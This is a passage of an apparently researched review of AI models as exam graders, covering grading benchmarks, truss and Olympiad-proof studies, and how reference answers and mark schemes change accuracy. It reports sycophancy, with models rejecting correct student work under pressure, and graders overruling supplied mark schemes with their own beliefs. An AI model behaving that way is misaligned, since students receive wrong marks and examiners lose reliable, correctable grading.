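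Researchers would have to estimate $\gamma$ separately for correct and flawed answers. A model that accepts everything grades all correct answers correctly and all flawed ones incorrectly, and a combined estimate could hide this. If the results of Zhou and colleagues apply here, $\gamma$ should be clearly positive for correct answers and perhaps close to zero for flawed ones.

The grading should be blind, no model should grade its own answers, and the answers should come from students. Examiners would have to check them, including any that reach the right result by bad reasoning. Zhou and colleagues already have much of the data this analysis needs. Each of their models attempted every question 64 times and graded a shared set of answers, though models wrote those answers too.

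Choosing suitable problems is getting harder because newer models solve nearly all of the UCL set, so it can no longer be used to compare graders that can solve a problem with those that can't. Harder problems would help only if different models fail on different ones. If every model solves the same problems, $s_{mp}$ is the same for all graders of a given answer, and $\gamma$ can't be estimated even with more grading data.

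## Are the best problem-solvers also the best graders?

Zhang and colleagues compared each model's grading on problems it had solved with its grading on problems it hadn't, but a university choosing an AI grader needs a comparison between models. Picking the model that solves the most problems works only if better solvers are also better graders.

### Why grading could be easier than solving, or harder

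A grader can check that 3 is a root of $x^3 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6$ with one substitution: $27 - 54 + 33 - 6 = 0$. A student finding the roots has to discover that the expression factorises as $(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$. Similarly, checking a finished Sudoku grid takes far less work than filling one in.

This shortcut doesn't work in every subject. To check a date in a history answer, for example, a grader has to know the date. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics were easier to check, relative to how often the models solved them, than questions about science or general knowledge.

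Long solutions also remove much of the advantage, because the grader has to be right about every step. Suppose an AI grader judges each step correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it clears a correct solution of 30 steps is

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$$

so it rejects 45% of perfect solutions. It also rejects about 99% of 30-step solutions that contain one error, since a false alarm anywhere has the same effect as finding the real mistake. In a test made up only of flawed solutions, this grader would look excellent.

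Partial credit is also hard to assign because a grader that notices a missing step has to decide whether the student skipped a routine line or the hardest part of the problem.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems and then checked their own steps. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. This shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving every step, which would have made the two shares equal. It does not establish that checking is easier than solving.

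### What the earlier benchmarks found

In 2024, researchers using CriticBench, a set of tests of how well models find and correct mistakes, reported that models better at solving problems also tend to be better at critiquing answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) asks models to choose the better of two answers, and Zhou and colleagues cite it for a similar correlation between judging and solving the same problems. Early results on ProcessBench, the collection that Zhang and colleagues used, showed the same pattern. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), o1-mini, a model specialised in reasoning, found errors better than the general-purpose GPT-4o, though all the models in these studies are now old.

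Zhou and colleagues later showed that the strength of the link between solving and grading depends on the difficulty of the problems. They measured grading by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers a model accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. A model that accepts everything scores 50%. Across their 15 models, solving and grading correlated above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average. The link was weaker on easy and hard problems. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% even as solving ability kept rising.

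Grading accuracy also depends on who wrote the answers. Lu and colleagues found that better solvers were generally more accurate graders, but they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in the same family. They accepted slightly fewer from models in other families. The more closely a grader's own solutions resembled the ones it was grading, the more wrong answers it accepted. A student who gets homework answers from a model related to the AI grader might therefore receive more generous marks than one who makes mistakes unaided, though Lu and colleagues didn't test students' work.

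Problem-solving scores can be misleading because many tests check only the final answer. In *ProcessBench* (2024), annotators checked solutions that had reached the right answer and found mistakes in 3.5% of those to school word problems, but in 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level mathematics problems. A model can therefore score well on hard problems while making the kind of mistake that a grader is supposed to catch.

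Training can also improve one skill much more than the other. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models that practised checking solutions became much better at detecting errors, while practice at solving improved this only marginally. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares models trained to check steps, and the best on ProcessBench had learned from an additional large set of solutions with labels on the individual steps. Two models that solve problems equally well may therefore grade quite differently, depending on their training.

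### Two hundred truss problems

*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, October 2026) compares solving and checking in thirteen much newer models, using 200 truss problems from statics, a standard first course in engineering. A truss is a framework of straight bars joined at their ends, like the ones that support roofs and bridges. Students work out the force in each bar and whether the load stretches it (tension) or squeezes it (compression).

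In one of the simpler examples, three bars form an equilateral triangle that stands on its two lower corners, with a load of 50 kilonewtons pressing down on the top. The two sloping bars share the load, so the force $F$ in each satisfies

$$2F \sin 60^\circ = 50$$

and each bar is under about 28.9 kilonewtons of compression.

The models first tried to solve all the problems from the text and a drawing. A problem counted as solved only if every requested quantity was right. Solving accuracy ranged from 64.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

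The researchers then had a program write student solutions and plant a single error in each. In 163 solutions, the student got the signs wrong in the first step, which made all the later forces wrong. In 52, the sizes of the forces were right but the student swapped tension and compression. The student asked only whether the work was correct, and the model had to mark the work wrong and identify the first wrong step.

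All the models scored between 90.4% and 100% on each type of error. Across 2,795 gradings, they marked flawed work correct only 30 times. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest solver, still found 91.4% of the sign errors.

The models differed much more when a student doubted correct work. The researchers gave them flawless solutions and a message from a student insisting that the answer was wrong. The student claimed that friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key all had a different result, and asked the model not to reply that the work looked right. This tested for sycophancy, the tendency to adopt what the user says or seems to want even when it is wrong. The models failed to confirm the correct work in 553 of 2,600 cases (21%).

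Some of those failures may have happened because the model couldn't solve the problem, so Apostolakis and colleagues looked separately at problems that each model had solved. Gemini 4 Argon rejected a correct solution to 1.6% of these problems, while GLM-5.3-Flash rejected 50.0%. The combined rate was 12.4% for the ten proprietary models and 34.6% for the three open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download.

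The paper's text gives exact scores for both solving and confirming correct work for eleven of the models:

| Model | Problems solved | Correct work confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.0% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
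| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |

The correlation between the two columns, calculated from these figures, is 0.55. With only eleven models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.87, so anything from no relationship to a very strong one is plausible. Including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which confirmed 56.5% of the correct work and solved between 65% and 74% of the problems, would raise the correlation to about 0.6.

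The exceptions are large. GPT-5.6 Sol's solving rate was 31 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Luna's, but its rate of confirming correct work was only two points higher. Luna solved 129 problems and confirmed 152 correct solutions, so at least 23 of the solutions it confirmed were to problems it had got wrong. Sol solved 191 problems and confirmed 156 correct solutions, so it rejected correct work on at least 35 problems it had solved.

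### How much the truss results prove

The study has no run in which a student asks a neutral question about correct work, so it can't show whether a model gave in to the student or tends to find fault with correct work anyway. The message also combined pressure with a claim that a professor and an answer key disagreed with the solution, which, if true, would be a good reason to suspect it. A competent tutor should still check the work and find it correct, but a different wording might produce quite different rates.

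The near-perfect error detection is less impressive than it looks, because the planted errors were in predictable places. The sign error was always in step 1, so a model that always answered "wrong, at step 1" would have scored 100% on those solutions. The swapped labels were in step 2 in 49 of the 52 cases. Most of the models can't have been calling everything wrong, because they usually confirmed correct work even under pressure. But GLM-5.3-Flash called about 46% of the correct solutions wrong, and this tendency may have helped it find the planted errors.

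The solutions were also typed, neatly numbered and limited to one error each. Real scripts are messier and contain several mistakes that interact. Each model answered each question only once, and some models were allowed to reason more than others. Apostolakis and colleagues describe the detection scores as an upper bound on what to expect in practice.

Testing whether models confirm correct work is still very relevant to tutoring. By the end of a statics course at Boston University in spring 2026, 51% of students were using language models for their coursework at least weekly. In most cases, the models confirmed correct work less often on the researchers' own problems than on textbook problems, by 19 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. If familiarity with the textbook problems explains this, students working on a lecturer's new questions would be more likely to be told that their correct work is wrong.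 For grading, the more obvious danger is a student who insists that wrong work is right, which TrussTutor-Bench doesn't test.

### Grading competition proofs

Mathematical Olympiads provide harder problems, and human experts have already marked many AI-written proofs on the competition's 0-to-7 scale. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) measured solving and grading on the same 30 problems. To measure solving, experts marked the proofs each model wrote. For the grading test, IMO-GradingBench, models graded 1,000 other proofs blind, marking each as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect.

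Five models took both tests. In the table, the mean absolute difference is a percentage of the seven marks available.

| Model | Score for its own proofs | Proofs put in the right category | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11.4% | 47.3% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% | 44.3% | 30.2% |
| o3 | 20.5% | 54.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 37.6% | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 65.7% | 50.2% | 18.4% |

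The last model reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote far better proofs than o3 but put fewer proofs in the right category. However, it had the smallest mean absolute difference, which suggests that its errors were more often between neighbouring categories, such as correct and almost correct. The correlation between proof-writing and choosing the right category is only 0.32. The correlation between proof-writing and the mean absolute difference is −0.68, meaning that better solvers tended to have smaller differences. Both correlations are weak evidence because they are based on only five models.

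The comparison may also be slightly unfair to Google's models. The 1,000 proofs came from Google's work on its own experimental systems, so the Gemini models were probably grading proofs written by closely related models. If the pattern that Lu and colleagues found holds here, this would have led the Gemini models to accept more wrong proofs.

These five models date from 2025. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open-weight models. The models graded Olympiad-level proofs blind, marking each only as correct or incorrect. Balanced accuracy, averaged over three sets of proofs and three sets of instructions, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The larger models were better, but Naik and colleagues consider the gap small given the large difference in scale.

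Almost all of the gap came from flawed proofs. The smaller models accepted 13.3 percentage points more of them on average, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes a model repeated the faulty argument and approved it. Other times it supplied a missing justification itself and passed the proof as though the proof had included it. All the models made this second kind of mistake. Mathematical ability can make a grader worse in this way, because only a model that can think of a plausible repair can be misled by it.

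The instructions mattered more than the choice of model. One set of instructions, which demanded strict step-by-step checking, lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3% because the model rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that the model may have missed how the parts of a proof fitted together. Another possible explanation is that even rare false alarms add up when a grader checks every step of a long solution.

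Better instructions helped the smaller models a lot. The researchers had each proof graded twelve times, using eight sets of instructions, and accepted it if it passed at least eight times. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2% without changing its ability to solve problems.

The stronger models lost their advantage on pass/fail decisions in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), where every model also received a correct solution. On 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts' pass/fail decisions 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These differences could easily be due to chance, and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs. A grader that failed every proof would have agreed with the experts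 71.5% of the time.

### When leniency decides the ranking

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, found larger differences between models. They took correct solutions to the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors designed to lose particular marks, producing 48 proofs. Two experts marked the proofs independently and agreed with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. When the models graded blind, none scored above 0.53.

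With the official solution and mark scheme, the cheap DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a kappa of 0.64, well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 0.45, Qwen3.5-27B at 0.30 and Kimi K2.5 at 0.28. Each kappa uses the most common mark from sixteen gradings. The order may reflect leniency more than mathematical ability, since the most lenient models had the lowest kappas. DeepSeek marked 0.62 below the experts on average, while the other three marked 1.38, 1.81 and 2.15 above them.

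A different grading procedure gives some idea of how much leniency mattered. Ospanov and colleagues had each model write a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate how fair the defended marks were, rating the promising ones more often. Gemini's excess fell from 1.38 marks to 0.34, and its kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63, close to DeepSeek's 0.66 under the same procedure. Kimi's excess almost disappeared too, but its kappa rose only to 0.35, so leniency wasn't its only problem. The test covered only 48 proofs of six theorems, so the ranking could easily change on another exam.

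### Seeing a gap and pricing it

Good solvers may have a greater advantage when proofs count towards an exam mark, because the grader then has to give more than a pass or fail. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that a grader that can't solve a problem may find a gap in a proof without being able to determine how many marks to deduct.

One argument is that a grader can't easily award partial marks for a proof without knowing how to complete it. Checking a proof is commonly thought to be easier than finding one, which is reasonable when the verdict is only correct or incorrect, because the grader can see whether each line follows from the ones before. A mark out of seven also depends on how much of the problem remains unsolved. If the missing step takes two routine lines, the student may deserve six marks, but a gap that looks the same may leave the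 student with one mark if it contains the main difficulty. A grader that doesn't know how to complete the proof can't easily tell these gaps apart. Its marks may even fall when a student has a good new idea, because the idea exposes difficulties that the grader hadn't noticed.

Dang and colleagues describe an existing system in which one copy of a model writes proofs and another grades them. In one case, the task was to find all functions that satisfy a certain equation. The proof established that $1/x$ was the only solution that never takes the same value twice, but it included an admission that the model couldn't rule out other kinds of solution. The AI grader passed it five times in a row. The researchers traced failures of this type to a loophole in the grader's instructions, so the case doesn't prove that the grader failed because it couldn't solve the problem. It does show that a proof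 can leave the main question open even when every claim in it is acceptable.

Their grading experiment is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench twice, first with only strict instructions and then also with three attempts at the same problem from their own system. Many of those attempts failed, but they could still help the grader see where the difficulties lay. With the attempts, the share of proofs it put in the right category rose from 28.1% to 49.8%, and the mean absolute difference fell from 25.9% to 19.9%.

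Pass/fail decisions improved much less. Without the attempts, the grader accepted 17.2% of the failing proofs and rejected 26.1% of the passing ones, a balanced accuracy of about 78%. With them, it accepted 26.9% of the failing proofs and rejected 8.8% of the passing ones, a balanced accuracy of about 82%. Knowing more about the problem therefore helped the grader far more in deciding how many marks to give than in deciding whether a proof passed, as expected from the argument.

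Another possible explanation is that the extra attempts simply made the grader less harsh, since Dang and colleagues wrote the strict instructions to make it suspicious of small flaws. With ordinary instructions and no attempts, the same model put 44.3% of the proofs in the right category, though its mean absolute difference was larger, at 30.2%. Testing the attempts with ordinary instructions would help separate the effect of knowing the problem from the effect of strictness.

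Grayzel's results fit the argument too. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were no better than the smaller models at pass/fail decisions, but their marks matched the experts' ranking of the proofs slightly better, with rank correlations of about 0.71 compared with 0.62 to 0.68. The models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so the study provides little evidence about marks in between.

Being able to solve a problem is not enough to know how many marks to deduct for a gap in an answer. GPT-5.5 had the official solutions to the Physics Olympiad questions, yet it matched the examiners' exact mark on only about a third of the answers that deserved partial credit. The right deduction depends partly on the examiners' conventions, which a solver can't work out from the problem.

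### When every model can solve the problems

Solving and grading ability can only be correlated across models that differ in how well they solve problems. If every model can solve nearly everything in a course, their solving scores are almost the same, and most of the variation in grading must come from something else, such as leniency, sycophancy or the instructions.

Suppose that each extra point of solving accuracy always brings the same average gain in grading, and that the variation from other causes stays the same. Let $r$ be the correlation in a varied group of models, and let $k$ be the spread of solving scores in a narrower group divided by their spread in the varied one. The correlation in the narrower group is then

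$$r' = \frac{kr}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2r^2}}$$

In TrussTutor-Bench, the solving scores of the eleven models have a standard deviation of 12.7 points. For the six that solved more than 90% of the problems, it is only 2.2 points, so $k$ is about 0.17. Given the correlation of 0.55 across all eleven models, the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.11 among those six. The observed correlation is 0.41, but with only six models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from strongly negative to nearly perfect.

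The real decline may be less steep than the formula predicts. Zhou and colleagues found that once a model could solve about 90% of easy problems, small further gains in solving came with large gains in grading. But solving scores near the top are imprecise. With 200 problems, a score of 94% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, nearly as large as the spread among the six best solvers.

If solving and grading scores were only weakly correlated among strong models, a university could no longer use solving scores to choose between them. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved one more of the 200 truss problems than Gemini 4 Argon but confirmed 41 fewer of the correct solutions. Solving ability might still help all the strong models grade, but equally.

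## Can a mark scheme make up for a problem the model cannot solve?

Most exams come with a mark scheme, so an AI grader rarely has to find the answer by itself. Checking whether a student's answer matches a model answer usually takes less knowledge of the subject than deciding whether it is right without one.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, used an accounting question that shows the difference. Abigail leases some telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying 3,000 dollars at the start, 9,000 after one year and 9,000 after two. The student has to show how the lease affects the accounts for 2023. An international accounting standard, IFRS 16, allows a simplified treatment for items of low value, which here means spreading the total of 21,000 dollars evenly over the two years. Nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense in dollars is

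$$\frac{21{,}000}{2} \times \frac{9}{12} = 7{,}875$$

Abigail has paid only 3,000 of that, so the accounts must also show 4,875 as owing.

A blind grader has to know that the simplified treatment exists and covers telephones. Otherwise it may accept the plausible answer of 3,000, the cash Abigail paid in 2023. A grader with the model answer only has to compare 3,000 with the correct figure, 7,875.

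But matching an answer to the scheme still takes some knowledge. One student might write "nine months at 875 a month", which is the right expense in another form. Another might subtract the 15 months still to run, 21,000 − 13,125, a valid method that the model answer doesn't use. A third might count eight months instead of nine, get 7,000, and then correctly subtract 3,000 to find 4,000 owing. If the scheme allows follow-through marks, the grader has to redo the last step from the student's wrong figure. These checks are easy here, but in harder subjects they can be nearly as hard as solving the original problem. In the UCL physics study, GPT-4 was given the correct formula and still rejected an equivalent one.

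### Twelve hundred answers, with and without a solution

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much a supplied answer helps a model grade. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with answers, spending about an hour on each. The other 40 questions, in mathematics and reasoning, came from an older public test called MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Human annotators labelled every response three times, counting it as incorrect if it contained any mistake. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

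Five of the models then acted as graders. In one task they judged a single response as correct or incorrect. In the other they saw a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the correct one. They did each task without a reference answer, then with one they had written themselves, then with one written by a human. The annotators had also labelled the graders' own responses, so the researchers could separate the questions each grader had answered correctly from those it hadn't.

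The table shows the graders' agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is the same as quadratic weighted kappa for right-or-wrong verdicts. The figures come from the paper's revised version of April 2026. Each cell gives kappa for the questions the grader had answered correctly, then for those it had got wrong.

| Grader | Single response, blind | Single response, human-written answer | Pair, blind | Pair, human-written answer |
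|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 / 0.16 | 0.59 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.30 | 0.92 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 / 0.13 | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0.56 | 0.67 / −0.08 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 / 0.08 | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.77 / 0.56 |

When the five graders graded single responses blind, their average kappa was 0.42 on questions they had known the answer to and 0.12 on questions they hadn't. When they were given the human-written answer, the averages were 0.59 and 0.65, so not having known the answer was no longer a disadvantage.

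Part of the blind gap may come from using kappa, which tends to be low when nearly all the responses fall into one category. This could happen on questions a grader gets wrong, because most other models probably get them wrong too. The pairs avoid this problem because each contains one correct and one incorrect response. On the pairs, the average blind kappa was 0.64 for questions the graders had answered correctly and 0.19 for the others. The human-written answer raised these to 0.86 and 0.74, closing nearly three quarters of the gap.

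This is stronger evidence than the UCL correlation that a mark scheme flattened GPT-4's pattern of over-marking, because it separates questions by whether the grader had answered them. It doesn't fully separate the grader's ability from the question's difficulty. The data would suit the comparison between graders described earlier, because all five graders marked the same responses and each failed on a somewhat different set of questions.

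The quality of the supplied answer sometimes mattered more than the quality of the grader. Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest of the five models, scored 0.54 and 0.56 on single responses when given human-written answers. GPT-4o, using its own answers, scored 0.52 on the questions it had answered correctly and only 0.13 on the roughly 30% it had got wrong. On pairs, GPT-4o with its own answers scored higher than Qwen on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly (0.86 against 0.78) but far lower on the rest (0.16 against 0.63).

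A supplied answer helped the graders whether a human or a model had written it, as long as it was correct. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders' overall kappa was 0.69 with human-written answers and 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified ones, a difference within the margin of error. It was 0.46 with no answer and 0.21 with answers that people had edited to make them wrong. A teacher can therefore let a model draft the solutions, as long as somebody who knows the subject checks them. MT-Bench's official answers, which GPT-4 wrote, show why the check matters. Of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues reviewed, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

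All of these models are now old, and they were grading other models' work, not students'. The all-or-nothing verdicts also leave out partial credit.

In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models that had answered a question wrongly still judged other answers to it accurately when given the correct one. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found in three languages that graders without the correct answer tended to give credit for wrong ones. Adding the correct answer reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in the most extreme settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgments where the researchers could compare them. Kranti and Vajjala recommend comparing a grader's verdicts with and without the correct answer on a sample before trusting it to grade without the answer.

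### When one model answer is not enough

A law essay or a summary has no single answer to match. *GPBam*, a benchmark of German public law exams, notes that solutions to legal cases can differ greatly in wording and still contain equivalent analysis. A grader that compares such work too closely with one reference answer may penalise a good answer that differs from it.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), models checked summaries of news articles for errors. Giving the grader the original article improved its precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to a real error. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. The reference summary alone was no better than grading with neither text, with a balanced accuracy of 0.552 compared with 0.565. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

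The same study supports the idea that information can make up for ability. Three graders, whose prices differed by a factor of at least ten, checked claims with and without the source text. The worst grader with the source reached a balanced accuracy of 0.775, while the best grader without it reached 0.587.

Giving a grader a single correct answer can also make it too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model compared answers to legal questions with the official ones and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, the model was stricter than the raters. It rejected 15% of the answers they considered correct and accepted 3% of those they considered incorrect. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the official one but less specific. Graders that don't see the official answer are usually too generous, so showing it to them may replace that error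 with a smaller one in the opposite direction.

### When the model disagrees with the mark scheme

A supplied answer is useful only if the grader follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders do so by replacing correct answers with wrong ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the original answer was Gianluigi Buffon. A plausible swap changed it to Jens Lehmann, and a random swap changed it to Joyce John II, who was not a footballer.

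The researchers generated a full-sentence response to match each version and paired both responses with both supplied answers. For the plausible swap, the correct verdicts were:

| Supplied answer | Response names Buffon | Response names Lehmann |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Correct | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Incorrect | Correct |

A grader that ignored the supplied answer and relied on its own knowledge would get the first row right and the second row entirely wrong. A grader that rejected everything in the second row would score 50% there.

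Thirteen models were tested on four public sets of factual questions. The drops were generally largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows six of the models' accuracy on SciQ, first with the original answer and then with the swapped one.

| Grader | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% → 35.1% | 84.7% → 69.1% |
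| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

The most common failure was to reject a response that matched the supplied answer. GPT-4o scored 49.8%, about what it would have scored by rejecting everything, since half of the responses contradicted the supplied answer. Llama scored only 36.2%, so even if it rejected every matching response, it must have accepted at least 28% of the contradictory ones.

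The graders could do the matching. When the researchers swapped in a wrong answer that the grader had given to the question, accuracy hardly fell. The failures were also worse for famous people and for facts that don't change over time, where a model's own knowledge is likely to be strongest. School science consists largely of facts that don't change.

Lee and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation that larger models don't overcome. Size made no consistent difference in their results, but models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four sets, and the thinking version of Qwen 3 30B lost 14 points, compared with 49 for the ordinary version. But telling GPT-4o, an older model, to reason step by step increased its drop on the random science swaps from 49 points to 66, because it wrote out its own view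 of the facts and then followed it.

Many mark schemes simplify or follow a local convention. A school may teach that gravity is 10 newtons per kilogram, so a 3-kilogram bag weighs 30 newtons and not 29.4. Physics courses often count work done by a gas as positive, while chemistry courses often count it as negative, so if a gas does 200 joules of work, the expected answer could be +200 or −200. An AI grader that applies its usual convention instead of the mark scheme's will take marks off students who answered as they were taught.

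Cases like these are closer to the plausible swaps, on which GPT-5 lost at most 1.3 points. Current models may therefore handle most of them correctly, though Lee and colleagues tested single facts, not real mark schemes. Even with a low average error rate, grading could be seriously wrong on one question, because a conflict between the scheme and the model would affect every student who followed the convention.

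### Keywords, criteria and marked examples

A grader can also have the right answer and apply the wrong standard to it. Wu, Saraf and colleagues at the University of Georgia studied this in *Unveiling Scoring Processes* (2024), using Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023 that is far behind current ones. The study's accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, but recent models still make the kind of error it describes.

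The model graded middle-school students' written answers to 12 science items. In one item, a girl drops red-coated chocolates into separate dishes of cold, room-temperature and hot water, and students explain what the particles are doing. The examiners had two kinds of mark scheme. The holistic scheme described proficient, developing and beginning answers. The analytic scheme listed separate rules, such as identifying both the water and the dye particles and saying that they move faster when the water is hotter.

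Wu and colleagues first asked Mixtral to write its own analytic rules and compared them with the examiners'. Seeing the holistic scheme helped it write similar rules, but seeing marked student answers did not. The marked answers came without reasons for the marks, which seemed to encourage it to look for shortcuts. In an example from the University of Georgia's summary of the work, a student mentioned a rise in temperature, and the model assumed the student knew the particles would speed up, although the student had not written this. GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake when it gave marks to physics explanations that contained plausible terms but no valid argument.

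The examiners' detailed rules raised Mixtral's accuracy from 33.5% to just over 50%, which is still too low for a usable grader. The test answers were spread evenly over two or three levels, so random guessing would have scored between 33% and 50%.

Other studies reached different conclusions about marked examples. In *SciEx* (2024), which used university science exams, adding marked examples or model answers generally improved the AI graders. Preliminary results on a single item in *GenAI-Enhanced Automated Scoring of Scientific Explanation Open-Ended Responses Using Learning Progression Rubrics* also favoured examples. A holistic scheme with examples reached a kappa above 0.65, while results with analytic schemes varied from one part of the explanation to another. Examples can show a capable model how strictly the examiners mark, even if they don't explain why an answer earned its mark.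 The evidence for detailed criteria is a little stronger. *Automated Scoring of Short Answer Questions with Large Language Models* (Frohn, Burleigh and Chen, 2025) tested three schemes on school mathematics and English questions, and several models graded better with more detail.

### How to write a mark scheme for an AI grader

The evidence supports some practical rules, although few of them have had a direct test on real exams:

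- Supply a worked solution and have someone who knows the subject check the reasoning as well as the result. Verified machine-written answers helped the graders in *No Free Labels* about as much as human-written ones, while wrong answers did more harm than having none.
- List acceptable equivalent forms, units and rounding, and state the least that a correct answer must contain. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* was too strict with answers that were right but less specific than the official one.
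- Where several different answers could be good, describe what they must all achieve instead of relying on one model essay. When Kumar and colleagues stated the requirements, false complaints about error-free work fell more than with any other information they added.
- Give each mark its own criterion and name the link or reason that earns it, not just the topic. "Says that particles move faster because the water is hotter" is harder to satisfy with keywords than "mentions temperature and particles". Splitting the Grover question into separate items brought GPT-5.5's marks much closer to the official ones.
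- Add a reason to every marked example. Wu and colleagues found that bare marks encouraged shortcuts.
- State every simplification and local convention, and tell the grader to apply it even where other courses do something else. Stronger instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on the random science swaps from 49 points to 34, so they help but need checking on a few real answers.
- Say how to treat errors carried forward and valid methods that the scheme doesn't list, and give the grader the student's earlier answers. In the Linux exam, models that saw each answer in isolation penalised the same changed file name again and again.
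- Send only the part of the scheme that applies to the question, and ask for the evidence behind each deduction. Kumar and colleagues found that ten irrelevant documents made graders miss slightly more errors, and that requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

Before marking begins, the examiner can test the scheme with answers whose marks are obvious. *GPBam* (2026) describes three controls: the model answer, the model answer to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts in the question. The first should get full marks and the other two almost nothing. It makes sense to add a correct answer by an unlisted method and a common wrong answer that uses all the right terms, since AI graders most often get those cases wrong.

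### When the mark scheme contains an error

If the answer in the mark scheme is wrong, an AI grader that follows the scheme exactly will fail every student who was right and give full marks to any student who made the same mistake as the person who wrote the scheme.

When given the deliberately wrong answers, the graders in *No Free Labels* still marked some correct responses as correct. Most of these marks were right by luck, because the grader had wrongly described the response and the supplied answer as matching. Occasionally a grader identified the supplied answer as wrong and overruled it. That helps one student, but the next student with the same answer may be marked wrong, and the examiner may never find out that the scheme needs correcting. A grader that is free to overrule a faulty scheme may also overrule a deliberate convention.

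A safer arrangement is to have the AI grader follow the scheme and report any suspected error separately, so that an examiner can decide. Neither Krumdick and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested this, and instructions only partly controlled the older models, so the examiner needs other ways to find errors. Before marking starts, the examiner can have a strong model solve every question several times without seeing the scheme, then look into each disagreement with the scheme. This won't catch an error that the model shares, and it will produce false alarms on questions the model can't solve. During marking, the examiner can also look for a "wrong" answer that many students gave, especially students who did well on the rest of the paper.

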